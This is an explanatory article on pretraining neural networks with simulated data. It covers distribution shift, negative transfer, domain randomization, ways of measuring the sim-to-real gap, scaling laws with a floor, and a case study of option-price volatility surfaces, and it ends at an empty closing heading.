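# Pretraining on simulated data for real-world use: when it helps, when it hurts, and what carries over

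## Pretraining on simulated data and what can come of it

Pretraining on simulated data means first training a neural network on examples generated by a computer program, then using it on real-world measurements, with or without further training. The program, called a simulator or generator, is a set of explicit rules, such as a physics solver or a random process, that can produce as many examples as needed. The idea dates back to at least the late 1980s, when engineers trained the Navlab self-driving vehicle partly on 1,200 synthetic pictures of roads.

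People usually pretrain on simulated data because real data are hard to get. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, name acquisition costs, privacy, safety and a shortage of labels as barriers. Labels are the correct answers that many training methods need alongside each example, and a simulator can produce them automatically. Whoever places a fire hydrant in a simulated street already has its exact position, while somebody has to draw a box around a hydrant in a real photograph. Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, regard these automatic labels as the greatest advantage of synthetic images because they let the dataset grow without human labour.

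The phrase "synthetic data" also covers text, images and recordings produced by another AI model, which are a separate subject. A simulator's errors are in rules that someone wrote and can change, while a learned generator's errors come from its training data and are much harder to locate. Some datasets combine the two methods. For *Motion Capture is Not the Target Domain*, Darwish, Doherty and colleagues (2026) took body movements generated by text-to-motion AI models, used fixed rules to compute what a sensor on each joint would read, and pretrained models for wearable sensors on the results. Because a learned model produced the movements, these data count as AI-generated rather than simulated.

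### What a simulator gets right and wrong

One example is floor plan generation, where the task is to fit a set of room shapes together into a flat, given a list of which rooms share a door. For *Mitigating Domain Shift in Conditioned Floor Plan Generation*, Ospici, Gueze and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that produces such puzzles with their solutions. It takes single room outlines, stretches them, adds random bumps and notches, packs between two and ten of them tightly together and cuts doors into the shared walls. The resulting 135,000 plans don't look like what an architect would draw. Their rooms have 8.83 corners on average, compared with 4.67 to 6.97 in three collections of real plans. But the plans always follow the rules of assembly, with no overlapping rooms, every door on a wall that two rooms share, and connections that match the list of doors.

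The lack of realism here was deliberate, but most simulators aim for realism and fall short. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unavoidable because every simulation relies on approximations. For example, a real robot's battery loses voltage under load, so its motors deliver less torque than they do in simulation. Real joints also have play in them, and real frames bend. Liu and David add that simulated data tend to be too clean, and that artificial noise is rarely as complex as real noise.

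### Three kinds of distribution shift

The simulated data are the source, and the real data on which the model has to work are the target. Any difference between them in the inputs, in the outputs or in the relation between the two is a distribution shift. Write x for an input, y for the correct output and p for how probable each is. The probability of a pair then splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

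*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) derives the three standard kinds of shift by holding one factor fixed and letting its partner change.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. In label shift, the distribution of outputs p(y) changes, but the distribution of inputs for each output stays the same. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) describes a case where prevention makes an infection rarer, but patients who catch it show the same clinical picture. In concept shift, the relation p(y | x) itself changes. A simulator without friction produces concept shift because the same push moves the same box differently than it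 would in the real world.

If only the inputs differ between simulation and reality, the simulator still gives correct outputs, but for the wrong mix of inputs, and simulating a wider range may fix this. If the relation between inputs and outputs differs, the simulator's outputs are wrong, and a model trained on more of them only learns the error more thoroughly. Simulated sources commonly bring several shifts at once. The invented floor plans have odd rooms (inputs) and odd layouts (outputs), and an architect given the same rooms and doors would often arrange them differently (the relation).

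### Zero-shot, fine-tuned and from scratch

Judging whether pretraining was worthwhile requires comparing three models on the same target data. The zero-shot model is trained on simulated data and tested with no further change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The fine-tuned model starts from those weights and trains further on target data. The from-scratch control is the same network, but it starts from random weights and trains on the same target data as the fine-tuned model.

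Joly, Cardoso and Gorce (2026), in *CorteXforge*, trained networks to identify which of 24 modulation schemes (ways of encoding data on a radio wave) a short recording contains. A network trained on a standard simulated dataset reached 61.4% accuracy on held-out simulated signals, but only 23.2% on signals that real radios had sent across a shielded room. Blind guessing would give about 4%, so some of what the network learned carried over, but too little to be useful. They then fine-tuned it on eight portions of the real training data, from 0.1% to all of it, and trained a control network from scratch on each. The fine-tuned network matched or beat the control every time, and its advantage was clearest on the small portions. All the recordings came from one room with little interference, so the result doesn't cover open-air transmission.

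Papers often lead with figures like the fall from 61.4% to 23.2%, but this one doesn't settle whether pretraining helps, because it compares one model's results on two test sets. That question requires testing two models, one pretrained and one not, on the same test set.

The term "zero-shot" also needs careful reading, because some models take a batch of solved examples as input and adapt to them without changing their weights. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robot Behavior Priors from Non-Robotic Synthetic Data*, call their model zero-shot because its pretraining included no robot data, and note that in use it always receives examples from the robot at hand. This use of the term is legitimate, but the test is easier than one with no target data at all.

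### Two things called negative transfer

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, gave the term a formal definition. Let A be a training procedure, S the source data, T the target data and R the expected error on the target. Negative transfer occurs when

R(A(S, T)) > R(A(∅, T))

where ∅ means that the data in that place are missing. Both sides use the same procedure and the same target data, so any harm must come from the source. For a pretrained network this means that it does worse than the from-scratch control even after fine-tuning.

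Many papers use the same words when a zero-shot model loses to the control. In the same notation that is

R(A(S, ∅)) > R(A(∅, T))

and it is a different claim, because only the right-hand model has had any target data. A better name is negative zero-shot transfer. It means that the simulation could not replace the real data, and it leaves open whether the simulation could add to them.

Rodriguez Manzi (2026), in *Volatility Surface Reconstruction Using Deep Learning Under No-Arbitrage Constraints*, pretrained three network designs on option prices from a textbook model and tested them on the US market. All three did worse zero-shot than when trained from scratch, which the thesis calls negative transfer. It describes fine-tuning as a recovery to roughly from-scratch level, but two of the three still had higher errors than from scratch, which is negative transfer in the strict sense. The convolutional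 network's error was 0.0046 from scratch and 0.0052 after pretraining and fine-tuning. For the U-Net, a related design, the figures were 0.0046 and 0.0054. The third design, a Transformer, improved from 0.0059 to 0.0054.

Leaving ties aside, four outcomes are possible.

| Zero-shot against from scratch | Fine-tuned against from scratch | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| better | better | simulation can stand in for real data | one floor-plan collection (Ospici and colleagues) |
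| worse | better | negative zero-shot transfer only; pretraining still pays | option prices, Transformer (Rodriguez Manzi) |
| worse | worse | negative transfer | option prices, convolutional network and U-Net (Rodriguez Manzi) |
| better | worse | the fine-tuning itself did damage | possible in principle |

The zero-shot win in the top row deserves some suspicion because the control had done badly. On a collection called MagicPlan, the network that Ospici and colleagues trained only on invented plans misplaced room corners by 23.32 pixels on average, against 29.10 for the same network trained on MagicPlan itself. A second network design had an error of 4.40 when trained on MagicPlan and 30.90 when trained on the invented plans. On another collection, RPLAN, the first network did worse than its control, with an error of 38.20 against 6.31.

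Negative transfer also depends on how much target data there is. Wang and colleagues point out that with no labelled target data, a control trained without the source data does little better than guessing, so transfer is unlikely to do worse, while with plentiful target data even a slightly mismatched source can hurt.

### Ways to adapt a pretrained model

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, usually in smaller steps than pretraining used. It can correct for poor pretraining better than methods that update fewer weights. In the analysis by Mikami and colleagues, enough real data can reduce the final error to zero even after poor pretraining, whereas freezing part of the network makes the pretraining error permanent.

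The opposite choice is to train only the last layer and freeze everything before it. This takes little compute and is hard to overfit, but it can only recombine features that the network already has. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compares the two. Full fine-tuning does better on test data that resemble the fine-tuning data. When the test data differ greatly, training only the last layer can do better, because full fine-tuning distorts features that were already good. The paper's remedy is to fit the last layer first and then train the whole network. This avoids the large, misleading corrections that a random last layer sends back through the rest of the network. In the paper's experiments, this sequence gave better accuracy on both kinds of test data.

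Adapters are a compromise in which the engineer inserts small new layers into the frozen network and trains only those. The original weights stay unchanged, and each new target requires little extra storage.

Co-training mixes simulated and real data in one training run, instead of training on simulated data first and real data second. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes it in robotics, where simulated demonstrations can improve real-world behaviour even when they look crude or show a somewhat different task. But in *Structure, Dimensionality, and Distribution Shape*, Bae and Cha (2026) pretrained a model on a badly matched synthetic set mixed with a few real brain recordings, and after fine-tuning it performed worse than a model with no pretraining.

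### Domain randomization

Domain randomization changes the simulator, whereas the methods above all change the model. It varies the simulator's settings so widely that real conditions have a good chance of falling within the range.

Domain randomization got its name and its standard demonstration from Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained networks to locate simple objects on a table from one camera image. The training pictures were rendered and deliberately unrealistic. Every surface had a random flat colour, gradient or checker pattern, and the lights, camera position and clutter changed between pictures. With enough variation, they wrote, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation". On 480 webcam photographs the detectors were accurate to about 1.5 cm, with no real images in the rendered training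 set. The error on simulated pictures was lower, at 0.3 to 0.5 cm, but the detectors were accurate enough on real images for a robot arm to pick objects out of clutter.

Tobin and colleagues credit earlier work on the idea. Other groups had randomized friction and time delays to make controllers robust, and Sadeghi and Levine had flown a real quadrotor with a controller trained in varied simulated scenes that used about 200 textures, most of them realistic. In 2018 OpenAI trained a robotic hand to turn objects in its fingers while varying sizes, masses and friction. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) notes that engineers usually calibrate the simulator to the real machine first, a step that summaries tend to leave out, and then randomize around that calibration.

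Later versions adjust the range of settings automatically during training, but *Physical AI* (2026) notes that this works only for the settings somebody chose to randomize. *World Models* (2026) raises the deeper problem that randomization varies numbers inside a fixed physics engine. If the engine treats every object as perfectly rigid, no choice of numbers will let it simulate a soft object like a sponge. In the terms used above, randomization handles a shift in the inputs well but a shift in the relation poorly.

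### The structure hypothesis

Rodriguez Manzi offers an explanation for why crude simulated data can help. Option prices have to obey a convexity rule, since breaking it would allow riskless profit. After fine-tuning, the two networks that had lost accuracy through pretraining still broke this rule less often than the same networks trained from scratch (33.4% of the time against 43.9% for the convolutional network). Rodriguez Manzi concludes that pretraining had transferred the general shape of the data but not the particular levels.

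In general, structural properties carry over from simulation to reality, but distributional properties do not. A structural property is a relation that holds across the data, such as smoothness, convexity, nesting or dependence between variables. A distributional property is how often particular values or patterns occur, including the average, the spread and the heaviness of the tails (how common extreme values are). The two categories overlap somewhat, because dependence between variables is formally also a feature of their joint distribution.

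The floor plans give mixed evidence. On RPLAN, the network trained on invented plans placed corners six times further off than the network trained on RPLAN, but its error on the connections between rooms was slightly lower (0.40 against 0.46, on a scale from 0 to 1), as the hypothesis predicts. On MagicPlan the pattern reversed, and the network trained on invented plans placed corners more accurately but had a higher connection error (0.42 against 0.33).

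Some findings count against the claim. Ospici and colleagues found that two sources with the same rules but different frequencies transferred very differently. When they left out the bumps and distortions, the plans still obeyed every rule of assembly, but the average zero-shot error rose from 36.67 to 60.18 pixels, so structure was evidently not enough without variety. Bae and Cha report a case in which the distribution of values decided the outcome, which they trace to how the model processes its inputs. The shape of the distribution had a large effect unless the model rescaled each stretch of input to a common mean and spread, in which case it had none.

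The claim would also be weaker if data with no structure helped about as much as highly structured data. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026), language models pretrained on random numbers did slightly better than models that started from random weights, possibly because any training leaves the weights in a more usable range. Comparing only with random weights will therefore tend to overstate the effect of structure, so a fair test of the hypothesis needs a second control, pretrained on data with the structure scrambled.

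## Measuring the gap between simulation and reality

How much simulated data differ from real data is a separate question from how much a model gains from the simulated data, and neither has a single accepted measure. Aljalbout and colleagues make this distinction in their survey of robotics and argue that, in practice, good performance on the real robot matters more than a realistic simulator.

### Error on the same real test

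The most direct measure of the gap is the zero-shot model's error minus that of the from-scratch control, on the same real test data:

gap = R(A(S, ∅)) − R(A(∅, T))

A positive gap means negative zero-shot transfer. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) reports 67.16% accuracy for a low-cost navigation robot after training on real images and under 35% after training on simulated ones. In fluid flow and combustion, *RealPDEBench* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on real measurements lowered the error by 9.39% to 78.91%. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares two published copies of one self-driving network, one trained in the CARLA driving simulator and one on real data. The two copies differed by up to a factor of ten on real camera frames. With a second network design, only one of the paper's three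 measures gave a usable result.

This method only works with enough real data to train on. The measured gap also depends on the network design. On the MagicPlan floor plans, it was negative with one design and positive with the other.

### Distances between datasets

A distance compares the two datasets directly, so nobody has to train a model for the task. The usual one for images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An existing image network turns every picture into a list of numbers, called features, and FID compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features in the real set (r) and the generated set (g):

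FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero when the means and covariances agree, even if the datasets differ in other ways. It is estimated from samples, and *FLORA* (2025) gives the variance of the estimate as roughly A/n_r + B/n_g, where n_r and n_g are the numbers of images in the two datasets and A and B depend on the dataset. Estimates from small samples are therefore noisy.

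For a physics simulator, engineers can use the offline replay error. They record a real robot's actions, feed the same actions to the simulated robot, and compare the states s at each of T time steps:

replay error = (1/T) Σ_t ‖s_t(sim) − s_t(real)‖²

This is cheap, but it only checks the simulator on movements that somebody has already recorded.

The measured distance between datasets is often a poor guide to whether data will be useful. *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026) reports an FID of 2.1 between real aerial training images and the test images. Adding generated images to the training set raised the FID to 21.3, yet the segmentation score rose slightly, from 76.5 to 77.6. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) reports a more mixed result. When recognition models were tested on synthetic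 face collections with a very high FID, their ranking was a poor match for their ranking on real photographs. Among the better collections, however, a lower FID did not reliably mean a closer match.

Marian, Kang and Buddery (2026), in *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?*, tested six image generators on three object-detection tasks. Many apparent links between distance and accuracy weakened once they accounted for the number of synthetic images added. Most of the images in these studies came from AI models rather than simulators, but the distance formula is the same for both. Distances can also reflect differences in what the datasets contain. *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026) addresses this by comparing images within groups that have similar metadata, which leaves fewer images per comparison.

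Battery research provides the clearest warning against relying on matched statistics. Engineers often reconstruct an electrode's three-dimensional structure from flat microscope images, then compute how well it conducts. Raissi and Upadhyay (2026), in *Matching two-dimensional statistics does not certify three-dimensional transport in battery electrodes*, searched for structures that match a real electrode on all the standard statistics of flat sections but conduct as badly as possible. For each of three electrodes, they found such structures, which conducted 10 to 88 times less than the real electrode. The statistics average over many short-range patterns, while conduction depends on a few long connections that the search had cut or narrowed. In the terms of the structure hypothesis, the distributional properties matched but a structural one was missing. These were deliberately chosen worst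 cases, however, and two ordinary generators came within 4% and 18% of the real conductivity.

### A classifier that looks for differences

Instead of choosing statistics in advance, one can train a classifier to tell simulated samples from real ones and see how well it does on new samples. If a is its accuracy on equal numbers of both, then

separability = 2a − 1

is 0 when the classifier is guessing and 1 when it is always right. Raissi and Upadhyay's classifier recognised flat sections of their worst electrolyte structure with 95–97% accuracy, so the images did contain information that the standard statistics had missed.

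The classifier's accuracy can be high for a trivial reason, such as one class being more common in the simulated set. *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (2026) controls for this by balancing the classes and by also training the classifier to separate two random halves of the real data, which should give 50% accuracy.

The main weakness is that a classifier detects any difference, whether or not it matters. Raissi and Upadhyay's classifier was almost 100% accurate on both ordinary generators, even though both got conductivity nearly right. When they blurred the images by merging blocks of four by four pixels, accuracy fell to 67% for one generator, so the classifier had mostly been detecting fine texture in that generator's images. Accuracy stayed at 96% for the other generator, even though its conductivity error was smaller.

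Classifier accuracy also has little room to show differences between simulators as it approaches 100%. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), a simple classifier separated real people from 24 user simulators with between 90.92% and 99.63% accuracy. The scores agreed with distribution distances, but they all fell in the top tenth of the scale.

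### Ranking robots in simulation

Roboticists also use simulators to choose between policies, the trained networks that control a robot. For this purpose the simulated success rates can be wrong, as long as the better policies still come out ahead. If x_i is the success rate of policy i in simulation and y_i its success rate on the real robot, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² · Σ(y_i − ȳ)²)

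where x̄ and ȳ are averages over the policies. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) introduced it for this use as the sim-to-real correlation coefficient.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out two problems with it. It penalises a simulator that gets the order right but doesn't follow a straight line, and it swings wildly when all the policies are about equally good. Spearman's correlation ρ, which applies the same formula to ranks, solves the first problem. But it treats swapping two nearly equal policies as no better than swapping a good one with a bad one. They therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

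V(i, j) = |y_i − y_j| if simulation and reality put i and j in a different order, otherwise 0

MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j V(i, j)

In an invented example, three policies have real success rates of 80%, 50% and 45%. A simulator that swaps the last two in its ranking has ρ = 0.5 and an MMRV of 0.033. One that swaps the first two has the same ρ but an MMRV of 0.20. However, MMRV is low for any simulator when the real success rates are close together, even one that ranks the policies badly.

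Recent papers such as *H2RBench* (2026) report all three measures. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) adds a second rank correlation, based on counting the pairs of policies that rank in the same or opposite order in simulation and reality. Agreement is now very high in some cases. *RoboWorld* (2026), which uses a neural network as the simulator, reports a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 over eight policies.

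None of the three measures shows whether a simulator is consistently too easy or too hard. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a video-generating model ranked eight policies accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. To measure this kind of error, *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) adds the mean bias error, (1/N) Σ(x_i − y_i), which is the average difference between simulated and real success rates. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so it can't replace the other measures.

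*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with real robots on nine tabletop tasks. It tests five policies under changes in appearance, object position, instruction wording, and the objects themselves. The table gives Spearman's correlation between each simulator's ranking and the real ranking.

| Simulator | Appearance | Position | Wording | New objects | Average |
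|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.000 | 0.800 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.575 |
| SIMPLER | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.200 | not tested | 0.400 |
| REALM | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

VLA-Arena's middling average includes a perfect ranking of policies under changes in wording and a useless one under changes in appearance. Li and colleagues, who built the SIMPLER simulator, had found a strong correlation between simulated and real results when testing older policies on other tasks and other robots. A good score therefore doesn't show that a simulator is reliable for policies it hasn't been checked on. The numbers are also rough, because with five policies, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers ρ from 1.0 to 0.9, and each policy had only five real attempts per task and type of change.

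### Measuring the gain

Let E_p(N) be the error of the pretrained model after fine-tuning on N target examples, and E_c(N) the error of the from-scratch control on the same N examples. The simplest measure of gain compares them at equal data:

error reduction = 1 − E_p(N) / E_c(N)

It applies only to the N that somebody chose, and it doesn't tell an engineer how much data collection the pretraining has saved. For that one needs the learning curves, which plot error against N. Starting from the pretrained model's error at N, one moves horizontally to the point N′ where the control reaches the same error:

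sample-efficiency gain = N′ / N, where E_c(N′) = E_p(N)

In *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*, Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) measured a gain of 3.25 at 1,000 examples for simulated airflow around wings. Measuring this gain requires training the control at many data sizes. The gain is undefined if the control never reaches the pretrained model's error, and where the control's error curve is nearly flat, a tiny difference in error produces a huge gain.

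Hu and colleagues measure training time instead. They take the best error of the control and count the weight updates that each model needs to reach it:

update ratio = updates for fine-tuning / updates from scratch

A ratio of 0.5 means fine-tuning reached the target in half the updates. The ratio excludes the resources used for pretraining, and a model can reach the target quickly but end up no better.

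### A scaling law with a floor

If a simulator is wrong about something, more data from it will eventually stop helping. In 2021 Mikami and colleagues proposed a formula for when that happens with synthetic images. With a fixed amount of real data for fine-tuning and n simulated images for pretraining,

test error ≈ D · n^(−α) + C

The first term shrinks as n grows, at a rate set by α. C, which they call the transfer gap, is a floor that no amount of simulated data can get below.

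They arrived at this from small experiments. Without pretraining, error usually falls as a power of the number of real images s, as B · s^(−β). With pretraining, the error still fell steadily as s grew, which suggested that pretraining changes the multiplier B. More simulated images helped less and less, so the multiplier needed a floor of its own. Putting these together gives the full law:

L(n, s) = δ · (γ + n^(−α)) · s^(−β)

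For a fixed s, this reduces to the shorter formula, with D = δ · s^(−β) and C = δ · γ · s^(−β). The floor, C, therefore drops as real data are added. They also proved an upper bound of the same form for a simple two-layer network, under assumptions that their experiments didn't fully meet.

The researchers rendered rooms containing about ten random objects each, with ten views of every room. They pretrained networks on four tasks, such as detecting objects and estimating which way surfaces face, then fine-tuned them on 1% of each of three standard photograph collections (about 12,000, 1,000 and 200 images). The short law fitted most combinations well from 1,000 to 64,000 rendered images, and the trend continued in two further tests with up to 1.28 million.

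They fitted the full law to one pair of tasks and got α = 0.544, β = 0.322, γ = 0.478 and δ = 41.8. These values imply that with only 1,000 rendered images, the floor makes up about 95% of the error. Rendering more images, however many, would remove only the other 5%, while doubling the number of real images would cut the error by about 20%.

Bigger networks had lower floors. Pretraining on scenes with more objects, random lighting and random backgrounds also lowered the floor, but the error fell more slowly with n. Adding textures to the objects raised the floor, perhaps because the networks learned to recognise objects by texture instead of shape.

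The fitted values are uncertain because changes in D and α can offset each other, leaving the curve almost unchanged. Mikami and colleagues therefore fixed D at 0.48 for all the short-law fits. The law also doesn't cover the from-scratch control, since its first term is infinite at n = 0. An engineer can use a good fit to judge whether more simulated data would help, but not whether pretraining was worth doing.

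Suppose, for example, that the error is 0.40 · n^(−0.25) + 0.10, where n is the number of simulated samples. With ten thousand samples the error is 0.040 + 0.10 = 0.140, and with a million it is about 0.013 + 0.10 = 0.113. A hundred times more data lowers the error by only 0.027, and no amount would lower it below 0.10. A better simulator with a floor of 0.05 and the same first term would give an error of 0.090 with only ten thousand samples, so improving the simulator would help more here than generating more data.

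### Later tests of the law

*Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern of diminishing returns for visual pretraining in general. Petrosyan, Mkrtchyan and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with simulated data in *Scaling Cheap Synthetic Pretraining Improves Indoor Radio-Map Prediction*. The task is to predict how much a radio signal weakens at every point in a building. They generated 128 million examples using invented floor plans and a crude simulator that leaves out several effects, including waves bending around corners. The target data came from a much more accurate simulator, which stood in for real measurements.

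They fitted the law to results from 2 to 16 million examples and used it to predict the results at 32 to 128 million. For their main network the fit was

relative error = 0.755 + 0.250 · (N / 2 million)^(−0.409)

where N is the number of simulated examples and 1 is the error at 2 million. The predictions were off by 3.33% on average, and by 7.10% for a second network. That sounds impressive, but simply assuming no improvement after 16 million would have been off by about 4.2% and 10.5%. The result supports a flattening curve more than it supports this particular formula. Both networks also did best before the end, at 64 million and 32 million examples.

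Petrosyan and colleagues also varied the quality of the simulator by capping the number of times a signal could bounce off walls at zero, two or five. Without fine-tuning, the average error was 10.50 decibels with no bounces and 8.99 with up to five. Full fine-tuning shrank the difference to 0.21 decibels (6.79 against 6.58). In one task with only 60 labelled target examples, the difference was still 1.87 decibels (9.68 against 7.81). A better simulator therefore helps most when target data are scarce.

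The law describes error after fine-tuning, but zero-shot error can behave differently. When Petrosyan and colleagues withheld the wall materials and all signal measurements from the pretrained network, its zero-shot error rose from 15.8 decibels after pretraining on 2 million simulated examples to 23.6 decibels after 32 million.

### How comparisons go wrong

A weak control, meaning a poorly performing network trained from scratch, makes pretraining look more useful than it is. Random weights often need larger training steps than pretrained ones, so a control trained with the fine-tuning settings may never train properly. Even a well-trained control can perform much worse than the best existing method. On one radio task, pretraining cut the error by 48% compared with training the same network from scratch, but by only 8% compared with the best entry on the public leaderboard.

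Test data that resemble the training data hide the gap. Pochinapeddi and colleagues put all examples of each wing shape in either the training set or the test set, so the network was never tested on a shape it had already seen. A simulator can also leak test answers into the training data if its designer fitted it to the test set. Petrosyan and colleagues checked for this by comparing the 25 building layouts in one benchmark with 50,000 generated layouts. They found no exact copies, and the benchmark layouts differed more from the generated layouts than the generated layouts did from each other.

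With only one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, researchers can't separate an effect from luck. Petrosyan and colleagues pretrained each network once, so the worse result at 128 million examples could have come from the extra data or from an unlucky run. Results can differ greatly between runs. In one of Raissi and Upadhyay's searches, the structure they found conducted 86 times less than the real electrode. When they repeated the search from a slightly different start, the new structure conducted 13 times less than the real electrode.

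An average across tasks can hide the result on the one task a user needs. When Petrosyan and colleagues increased the number of simulated examples from 2 million to 128 million, their main network's error fell by 29.5% on one task but by only 1.9% on another. Someone who needs only the second task would have gained little from the extra 126 million examples.

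## Option prices: trained on a textbook model, tested on the US market

In an engineering thesis at the University of Buenos Aires, Rodriguez Manzi trained networks to fill gaps in tables derived from option prices. The thesis is the source of the idea that structure carries over from simulation but levels do not. Its evidence depends on a rule that option prices must obey.

### Implied volatility

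A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, on a fixed date, and a put option is the right to sell it on the same terms. Both are worth more when the share price is likely to move a lot, which volatility measures as the standard deviation of yearly returns. The Black–Scholes formula calculates an option's price from the volatility. Because the price always rises with volatility, one can also use the formula to find the volatility that matches an option's market price, called its implied volatility.

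The formula assumes that a share has one constant volatility, so every option on it should have the same implied volatility. But on stock markets, options with low strikes usually have higher implied volatilities because investors worry more about large falls than large rises. For a single expiry date, traders call the curve of implied volatility against strike a smile. The smiles for all expiry dates make up the volatility surface. Banks need the whole surface to price more complicated contracts, but many strikes hardly trade, so the missing parts have to be estimated.

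The Heston model, published in 1993, explains the smile by letting volatility itself change at random. If S is the share price and v its variance (volatility squared), then

dS = (r − q) · S · dt + √v · S · dW₁

dv = κ(θ − v) · dt + ξ · √v · dW₂

Here r is the interest rate, q is the dividend rate, and dW₁ and dW₂ are random shocks with correlation ρ. The variance drifts back towards a long-run level θ at speed κ, and ξ sets how much it fluctuates. When ρ is negative, volatility tends to rise as the price falls, which produces the higher implied volatilities at low strikes. The five parameters κ, θ, ξ, ρ and the starting variance v₀ determine the entire surface.

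### The butterfly rule

Suppose someone buys one call with a strike of 95 and one with a strike of 105, and sells two with a strike of 100, all with the same expiry date. This combination, called a butterfly, pays up to 5 if the share ends near 100 and nothing if it ends below 95 or above 105. It can never lose money at expiry, so if it cost less than nothing to set up, the buyer would have a riskless profit, or arbitrage. The prices C must therefore satisfy

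C(95) − 2 · C(100) + C(105) ≥ 0

Call prices have to be convex in the strike, which means the price at one strike can't lie above the straight line between the prices at the strikes on either side. According to *No arbitrage global parametrization for the eSSVI volatility surface* (2022), butterfly arbitrage is ruled out exactly when call prices are convex and stay within an upper and a lower bound.

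Rodriguez Manzi applies the convexity test to a different quantity, total variance, which is w = σ²τ for implied volatility σ and time to expiry τ. The thesis requires w to be convex in k = ln(K/F), where K is the strike and F is the forward price, the price agreed today for delivery at expiry. This is simpler than the exact rule, which Clevenger and Wan (2026), in *WSVI*, write as

g(k) = (1 − k·w′/(2w))² − (w′²/4) · (1/w + 1/4) + w″/2 ≥ 0

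where w′ is the slope of w and w″ its curvature. At k = 0, if the slope is zero, this reduces to 1 + w″/2 ≥ 0, so total variance can curve downwards quite strongly (to w″ = −2) before anyone can make a riskless profit. Clevenger and Wan construct a W-shaped smile with a curvature of −0.40 in the middle and no butterfly arbitrage at any strike. A curve can also be convex and still break the exact rule, if it is too steep. The violation rates in the thesis are therefore rates of non-convex total variance, which is only a rough indicator of arbitrage.

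### The two datasets

Rodriguez Manzi simulated 10,000 Heston surfaces, 8,000 for training and 1,000 each for validation and testing. For each surface, Rodriguez Manzi drew the five parameters at random from ranges typical of stock markets, with ρ always negative, and computed implied volatility at 200 points, covering eight expiry dates and 25 strikes.

The real data came from options on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. After removing illiquid options and obvious errors, Rodriguez Manzi interpolated each day's quotes onto the same grid and kept 3,900 surfaces. He used the 2,912 from 2008–2021 for training, the 501 from 2022–2023 to decide when to stop training, and the 487 from 2024–2025 for the final test. Surfaces change little from one day to the next, so splitting by date kept near-copies of training surfaces out of the test set.

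Simulated volatilities were spread widely between 10% and 40%, while real ones clustered around 15–20%, with a heavy right tail from crises such as 2008 and the COVID crash of 2020. Heston surfaces are also smooth everywhere and fully described by five numbers, but real surfaces have kinks and smiles that change irregularly between expiry dates.

During training, the program hid 30% of the available points at random, and the network had to predict them from the rest. Three designs, each with roughly 288,000 weights, went on to be tested on the real data. The convolutional network (CNN) combines neighbouring points on the grid. The U-Net also works on lower-resolution copies of the grid, which lets it combine points from a wider area. The Transformer can use any observed point directly, however far away.

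### Results

The errors below are in units of volatility, so 0.0046 means 0.46 percentage points. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, while root mean squared error (RMSE) gives large errors extra weight. A calendar violation is a point where total variance falls as the expiry date gets later, which would also allow a riskless profit. SVI is a standard five-parameter curve that banks fit to each smile separately.

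| Model | RMSE | MAE | Convexity violations | Calendar violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, from scratch | 0.0046 | 0.0019 | 43.9% | 1.4% |
| CNN, fine-tuned | 0.0052 | 0.0029 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| U-Net, from scratch | 0.0046 | 0.0018 | 42.0% | 3.1% |
| U-Net, fine-tuned | 0.0054 | 0.0033 | 35.3% | 1.0% |
| Transformer, from scratch | 0.0059 | 0.0023 | 44.9% | 0.5% |
| Transformer, fine-tuned | 0.0054 | 0.0025 | 42.3% | 0.2% |
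| SVI | 0.0100 | 0.0059 | 2.1% | 2.2% |

Even after the "recovery" from the zero-shot failure, the pretrained CNN's RMSE was 13% higher than that of the same model trained from scratch, and the U-Net's was 17% higher. Their MAEs were 53% and 83% higher. Pretraining reduced the Transformer's large errors but slightly increased its typical error, as measured by MAE, although the thesis presents the Transformer as the one clear beneficiary of pretraining.

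### The case for structural transfer

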